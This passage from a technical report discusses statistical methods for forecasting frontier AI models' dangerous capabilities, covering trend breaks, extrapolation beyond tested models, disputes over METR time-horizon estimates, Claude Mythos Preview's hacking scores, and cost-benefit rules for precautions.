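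The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including AI models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier AI models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its AI models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

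This report's rough check uses Epoch AI's public scores for the record-setting AI models at the start and end of each period. The last column counts the time up to 1 September 2026, when no AI model had yet beaten Claude Fable 5's score from June.

| ECI points per year | Early 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Autumn 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic only | 12.9 | 22.4 | 16.9 |
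| All developers | 14.8 | 18.2 | 13.5 |

Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of 1.7 if the comparison ends in June and 1.3 if it ends in September. For all developers together, the factors are 1.2 and 0.9, respectively. Some of Anthropic's acceleration therefore looks like catching up with the frontier, and a few months of slower progress can shrink the estimate. METR had later and unpublished results, so its figure deserves more weight than this check. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify the conclusion.

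*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the current acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. If that is right, a regression on compute would either miss the acceleration or show it as an intercept that rises faster than before. METR tentatively estimates that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

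That explanation matters for forecasts because AI's contribution could keep growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that research labour is only one input to progress, so doubling the pace of progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times. Further improvements also get harder to find, so even holding the new pace requires more and more help from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the effect could compound very quickly. In that case the date slope would keep rising, and a straight line fitted to the past year would again be too low. If the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's help, the slope would level off or fall. One year of results from one company is not enough to tell which will happen.

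### Letting the curve change

The simplest remedy is a breakpoint, with one intercept and slope before a certain date and another pair after it. The analyst can choose the date in advance or estimate it from the data. A breakpoint suits a sudden change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, but at first the analyst has very few results for fitting the new curve.

Breakpoint detection also produces false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method usually detected the change within two to three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. If a real acceleration had a 20% chance of occurring in a given period, an alarm would be correct only about 40% of the time, even if the method caught every real one. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

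The date of a break can be uncertain too. In the real data, the same method put the break in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. Progress went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, which was 1.95 times as fast and just short of the factor of two set as the threshold for an alarm. In a similar analysis, Epoch AI also dated the break in the ECI to April 2024, with an acceleration of 90%, but dated the break in METR's time horizons to October, with an acceleration of 40%. An analyst who treats a single date as known will be overconfident about the slopes before and after it.

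If change is gradual, the slope can follow a random walk instead:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + eₜ, eₜ ~ Normal(0, ω)

Each quarter's slope equals the previous quarter's plus a random step. The analyst estimates the typical size of this step, ω, together with the model's other parameters. The intercept can vary over time in the same way. This is partial pooling across time, because the estimate for a quarter with few results also draws on results from neighbouring quarters. None of the studies above fits such a model to dangerous-capability results, so the numbers here are invented.

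Suppose the current slope is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and ω is 0.2. A year ahead, the variance of the slope is 0.3² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5. For a new AI model at x = 3, with the intercept and individual uncertainties from the earlier constructed example, the standard deviation of the predicted logit rises from 1.27 to 1.75. This loss of precision is appropriate if slopes really drift.

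There may be too little data to estimate ω well, however. With a handful of AI models per quarter, drift is hard to distinguish from individual effects, and the prior largely determines how far the curve can move. The random walk also treats a rise and a fall as equally likely at every step, so its central forecast continues the latest slope and would still lag behind progress that kept accelerating.

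Down-weighting old results requires no assumption about how the relationship changes. With a half-life of six months, a result from a year ago counts a quarter as much as a new one. If testers have examined one model a month for three years, the 36 results then carry about as much information as 17 equally weighted ones. A three-month half-life reduces that to about 9. The estimated slope for compute can lose even more information, because the older models often include the small ones that show how dangerous capabilities vary with compute, and recent frontier models are too similar to each other to replace them.

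### Rolling tests

An analyst can choose among these remedies with a rolling test, which repeatedly fits the equations to earlier AI models and predicts later ones. Pimpale and colleagues used this kind of test for their routes, and Epoch AI used it for its eight curves. Splitting the data at random would make the test too easy, because the equations would be fitted to AI models released in 2026 before predicting one from 2025.

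The predictor values must also be the ones that were available on the forecast date. Epoch AI keeps refitting the ECI, so testing a 2024 forecast with today's values uses information that nobody had in 2024. Using revised compute estimates causes the same problem if the revisions came after the forecast date.

Rolling tests use up data quickly. The first few results serve only for fitting, and forecasting further ahead leaves fewer results to test against. The errors also overlap, because one surprising AI model adds to the error of every forecast made before it. Epoch AI dealt with this by dropping one observation or a block of them at a time and checking whether a different curve came out best. It treated every curve that came out best in at least 5% of these trials as a serious contender.

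Repeated testing costs money, but the curve can be re-estimated for a new period without testing every AI model. Zhang and colleagues chose AI models that covered the range of compute and reduced the curve's uncertainty as much as possible. About 20% of the full testing budget gave nearly the same curves as testing everything, and 5% was enough on two benchmarks. The saving would be smaller for dangerous capabilities, because testers have far fewer AI models to choose from.

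A remedy can outperform the alternatives in every past test and still fail the next time the relationship changes. In a rolling test that ended in August 2024, a single straight line would have looked adequate. Ho and colleagues extended such a line from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year, because every AI model that advanced the frontier in that period was a reasoning model. The analyst can allow for this by using the error from the worst period in the test, rather than the average error, as a guide to how wrong the next forecast could be.

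## Predicting the next frontier system

Forecasting the next frontier system usually requires extrapolation, which means predicting at values of training compute, release date or benchmark scores outside the range of the AI models already tested. The hierarchical model still produces a forecast there, but the forecast assumes that the fitted curve keeps its shape beyond that range, and analysts cannot check this with the existing results.

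### Outside the tested range

A frontier system is almost always outside the range because it is more capable than the AI models before it. In data from Epoch AI, 13 reasoning models had the highest ECI score on the day they came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The typical record beat the previous one by only about 2 points, but testers don't run dangerous-capability evaluations on every record-setter immediately, so the gap from the last evaluated model can be larger. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip a release or publish a result long after it. The frontier meanwhile rises by about 14 points a year. Evaluation results that end at an ECI score of 155, the frontier in December 2025, would be 15 points behind by 1 January 2027, when Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170.

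An AI model can also be unlike anything tested even if each of its predictor values is within range. Suppose the tested AI models have a correlation of 0.95 between log compute and release date. A new model has compute one standard deviation below average and a release date one standard deviation above average, as a small distilled model might. Neither value is unusual, but the combination is. Statisticians measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which for two standardised predictors u and v with correlation ρ is

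d = √[(u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)]

The distance is 6.3 for this small model and 1.0 for one that is a standard deviation above average in both predictors. The small model is therefore as far from the data as a value 6.3 standard deviations from the average of a single predictor. Checking each predictor's minimum and maximum would miss this hidden extrapolation.

For closed systems, the analyst may not know how far a new AI model lies outside the range of earlier ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record for 62 selected AI models and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a time horizon. A regression of time horizon on compute could therefore use only those seven, all of them older closed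 systems.

The test can change too. Costa compared the two versions of METR's task suite using seven AI models that METR had measured on both. On a logarithmic scale, differences between AI models were 1.2 times as large on the newer version, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so combining results from the two without adjustment would exaggerate progress.

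### The constructed example at an index of 170

Suppose the AI models tested in the constructed example had indices up to 155, and a developer is about to release one at 170, which gives x = 3. With the same fitted values as before, the predicted logit is −2 + 1.5 × 3 = 2.5, a success rate of 92%. The variance is

0.4² + (3 × 0.5)² + 0.8² = 0.16 + 2.25 + 0.64 = 3.05

and the standard deviation is 1.75. Uncertainty about the slope now makes up 74% of the variance, compared with 24% at an index of 150. The 90% range for the success rate runs from 41% to 99.5%, and the chance that it exceeds one half is about 92%.

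This range allows for error in the slope but assumes that the same slope applies beyond 155. Each row of the table instead uses the fitted line up to 155 and a different slope beyond it.

| Slope beyond 155 | Central success rate | Chance above one half | Chance above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 56% | 58% | 1% |
| Half | 80% | 83% | 14% |
| Unchanged | 92% | 92% | 40% |
| Double | 99% | 98% | 77% |

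All four curves fit the tested AI models equally well because they are identical over the tested range. The choice of curve matters less for a danger threshold of 50%, which the line has already passed at 155, than for a threshold of 95%. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that the new AI model will sometimes succeed, but not that it will succeed reliably.

If the AI model does not exist yet, its index is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on 1 January 2027 runs from 166 to 176. Adding that uncertainty to the example raises the standard deviation only from 1.75 to about 1.81. But Epoch AI's interval is also based on a straight-line trend. The interval widens from 8 points in June 2026 to 10 points at the end of the year, and Epoch AI marks every date after 9 June as beyond the fitted range.

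### Growth curves that agree about the past

Time horizons are a real example of the same problem. In February 2026 Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's results with a Bayesian model that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Moss tried four curves for how ability grows over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, a quadratic and a power law both allow faster growth, and a saturating curve levels off.

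The four curves fitted the data about equally well. Each had a Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, of 0.067, and they scored almost the same on a measure of how well they would predict withheld results. Their forecasts differed greatly. An equal mix of the two accelerating curves gave a date of about April 2031 for 80% success on tasks that would take a person 125 years. The saturating curve almost never reached even a one-month task. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so its results could not rule out a ceiling between 30 hours and a month.

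METR staff replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably favour a straight line or slight acceleration. Moss then refitted the curves with the older AI models included, and the curves' scores were even closer together. The older results also contain a change of pace around 2024, which no single smooth curve fits well.

Moss raised a separate problem with forecasts of 80% success. Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model, and one standard deviation of that difference is equivalent to multiplying the task's length by 4.7. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% time horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but under one minute on a task chosen at random. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. METR staff replied that their method is closer to the random-task definition. Alexander Barry, a statistician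 who works with METR, had built another Bayesian version that gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice METR's.

Barry suspected that the two Bayesian results differed because Moss treated measured and estimated task lengths alike. Treating them alike matters most for the strongest AI models, because METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

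In March 2026, METR published a note by Barry on how much modelling choices affect time horizon estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, near the upper end of the task lengths in the suite. Fitting other reasonable curves changed this estimate by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the 50% horizon to about seven hours. Correcting for errors in task lengths could reduce the 12-hour estimate by 25 to 40%, though Barry considered that range very uncertain.

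In one check in the note, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on its actual results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When there are few long tasks to constrain the curve, results on easy tasks can strongly affect the estimate for hard ones.

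Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these analysis choices, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's published intervals include that uncertainty, but they are too wide to show which growth curve is right.

Task difficulty rises unevenly with task length, even within the tested range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve scored better on average than a straight line on withheld tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the suite should follow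 the same line, and another flat or steep stretch could begin just beyond the suite's longest tasks.

### A predicted plateau and an early miss

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

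The ceiling implied by that date soon proved too low. This kind of S-shaped curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 must level off below about five hours. Ge and colleagues dated their paper 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

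Their fitting method helps explain the miss. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR uses its logarithm. A 10-minute error then counts the same for an AI model with a 15-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon, so the few newest AI models largely determine the curve's shape. METR also objects to S-shaped fits because the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

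Ge and colleagues also proposed a second equation, in which the time horizon is the product of one S-shaped curve for the base model and another for reasoning. In this equation, the inflection point for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026, and the forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July. The results for Opus 4.6 do not refute the equation, and METR's task suite cannot test it properly because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Other tests show no sign of a plateau. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks AI models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026.

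The researchers acknowledged the weaknesses of their approach. They tested their equations on the same data they used to fit them, and the two-part version has more parameters than METR's. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and the four curves in Moss's analysis support that part of their argument.

Forecasters who expected continued growth were also wrong, but their forecasts were too low. On 14 January 2026, when the best AI model was Claude Opus 4.5 with a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that Cotra abandoned the forecast in February because Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, only one doubling short of the year-end median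 with ten months to go. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

The 12-hour figure was imprecise, but the results on individual tasks were consistent with it. Opus 4.6 solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Cotra's original median already allowed for some acceleration, because the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The 80th percentile of that original forecast was still far below the revised guess.

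Cotra also gives a reason the curve might bend upward beyond the tested range, where the relationship between task length and difficulty could change. A person debugging one program has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a team can divide a month-long project into smaller parts. If AI models can do the parts and keep good records, one that handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on much larger projects. Cotra doubts that this will work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

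### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, exceeded forecasts in one dangerous domain, hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the ECI's method. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

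The jump was mainly in developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in finding flaws. In May, reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program, and raised four false alarms. A single forecast for "hacking" would hide the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them.

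Whether Mythos Preview was also ahead in general capability depends on the index. Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI, distinct from the public one, that includes additional benchmarks (Anthropic, 2026). On Anthropic's figures, the line through its earlier AI models rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates that growth sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend begins with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it begins with Opus 4.6. The faster slope in the Opus 4.6 case depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

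In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an outside estimate that put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, roughly on trend. Epoch AI's later trend line gives 159.5 for the model's announcement date, so a score of 161 would be only about six weeks ahead. The estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it is not independent evidence against Anthropic's figure, and Todd notes that the conversion probably came out slightly too high. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and work by AI agents, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. Both results would then be reasonable for a model that improved most in coding.

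The disagreement grew when forecasters converted these scores to time horizons. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted 16 hours using a regression on general capability fitted to 14 reasoning models. Todd used Anthropic's index and predicted about 40 hours. Forecasting AI Futures converted the acceleration factor of 4.28 into extra doublings and predicted 87 hours. Donahue's regression had an R² of 0.977, but a close fit within the range of the data is weak evidence about a point beyond it. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, but its suite cannot distinguish 40 hours from 87.

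In the hierarchical equations, an AI model that is on trend in general capability but well ahead in hacking has a large positive individual effect. If hacking ability normally grows by the equivalent of 14 index points a year, a seven-month lead equals about 8 points, which adds 1.2 to the logit in the constructed example. At an index of 160, this would raise the success rate from 73% to 90%. With an individual spread of 0.8, a lead this large should occur in about one in 16 AI models, and a lead of 13 months, the top of Epoch AI's interval, in about one in 440.

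The deviation might instead be shared by a whole model family or reflect a change in the curve. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude are strong at coding relative to their general index, which is a reason to include a family effect for hacking. But GPT-5.5, from another developer, was also ahead of the Cyber-ECI trend. If several developers' next models are ahead too, the relationship between general capability and hacking has probably shifted, and the intercept or slope should change for all models.

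### Ways to handle extrapolation

Forecasters can respond by averaging the forecast over several curve shapes. In the constructed example, weighting the four curves equally gives an 83% chance that the success rate exceeds one half, compared with 92% from the straight line alone. The chance that it exceeds 95% falls from 40% to 33%. The curves fit equally well, so the weights have to come from arguments such as Cotra's about dividing up long projects. Publishing each curve's forecast beside the average lets readers who disagree with the weights substitute their own.

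Heavy-tailed individual effects address a different problem, a single AI model far above the trend line. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 gives only a 0.13% chance that an AI model lies 2.4 or more above the line on the logit scale. A Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale has thicker tails and gives 2%. It also shrinks surprising results less, so a strong test result from an exceptional AI model has more effect on the estimate. It would help with a case like Mythos Preview but hardly at all with a change in slope, which affects every new AI model.

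The analyst can also decline to give estimates above a set limit, as METR effectively does at 16 hours. This prevents a figure such as 87 hours from looking like a measurement. But a developer still has to decide whether to release the AI model, and people may take a missing estimate as a sign of safety. A limit therefore needs a rule for what happens beyond it, such as requiring new, harder tests before release.

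Testing checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, shortens the extrapolation. Suppose testers examine a checkpoint at an index of 163 and measure its logit as 1.45, exactly on the line, with a standard error of 0.3, and that the individual effect can change by a standard deviation of 0.4 before training ends. The remaining 7 index points add 1.05 to the logit, with an uncertainty of 0.35 from the slope. The forecast for the finished model is still 2.5, but its standard deviation drops from 1.75 to about 0.6, and its 90% range narrows to between 82% and 97%.

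The gain from testing a checkpoint depends on how much the AI model changes afterward. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, while the version released in April was much stronger. Some outsiders concluded from tests of the early version that the model was unremarkable. Checkpoint tests are most useful when testers repeat them throughout post-training, since a developer may add the skill being tested during that stage.

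### Deciding with a wide prediction

A wide prediction can justify precautions that a narrow one with the same centre would not. Suppose precautions such as restricted access cause a loss of 1 unit whether or not the AI model is dangerous, and fully prevent a loss of 20 units if it is. They are then worth taking whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 20, or 5%. The two AI models below both have a predicted logit of −1.5, which corresponds to a success rate of 18%, and each counts as dangerous if its actual success rate is above one half.

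| Prediction | Standard deviation | Chance of danger | Expected loss without precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to tested AI models | 0.8 | 3% | 0.6 |
| Far from tested AI models | 1.75 | 20% | 3.9 |

Precautions costing 1 unit are worth taking for the second AI model but not for the first. The extra width changes the decision because the loss is so much larger than the cost. If the loss were only 4 units, precautions would be worth taking only if the chance of danger were at least 25%, and neither AI model would reach that.

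A critic can object that uncertainty alone would then justify restricting every new system. As the standard deviation of the prediction grows, the chance of exceeding the threshold approaches 50% whatever the central prediction. Predictions for frontier systems nearly always require extrapolation, so the rule seems to make restriction more likely when less is known, and anyone who wanted to restrict an AI model could simply assume more uncertainty.

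The width of a forecast range needs evidence, just as its centre does. If an analyst's 90% ranges for past frontier systems contained every result with room to spare, they were probably too wide. This check is weak when there are few systems, because ten well-calibrated 90% ranges would all contain their results about 35% of the time. It can still reveal a standard deviation several times larger than past errors.

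A wide prediction does not always lead to precautions. With a standard deviation of 1.75, an AI model with a predicted success rate below about 5% stays under the limit. In the constructed example, a model with an index of 140 has a 1.3% chance of being dangerous, so it needs no precautions at this cost ratio.

The developer can test the remaining AI models before taking other precautions. Suppose an accurate evaluation costs 0.1 units. Testing the second AI model in the table and restricting it only if the result is positive has an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.3, compared with 1 for restricting it without a test. The objection is strongest where no accurate test exists, as with help for novices in a biology laboratory. In that case, the developer must either accept the cost of precautions or pay for a better evaluation.
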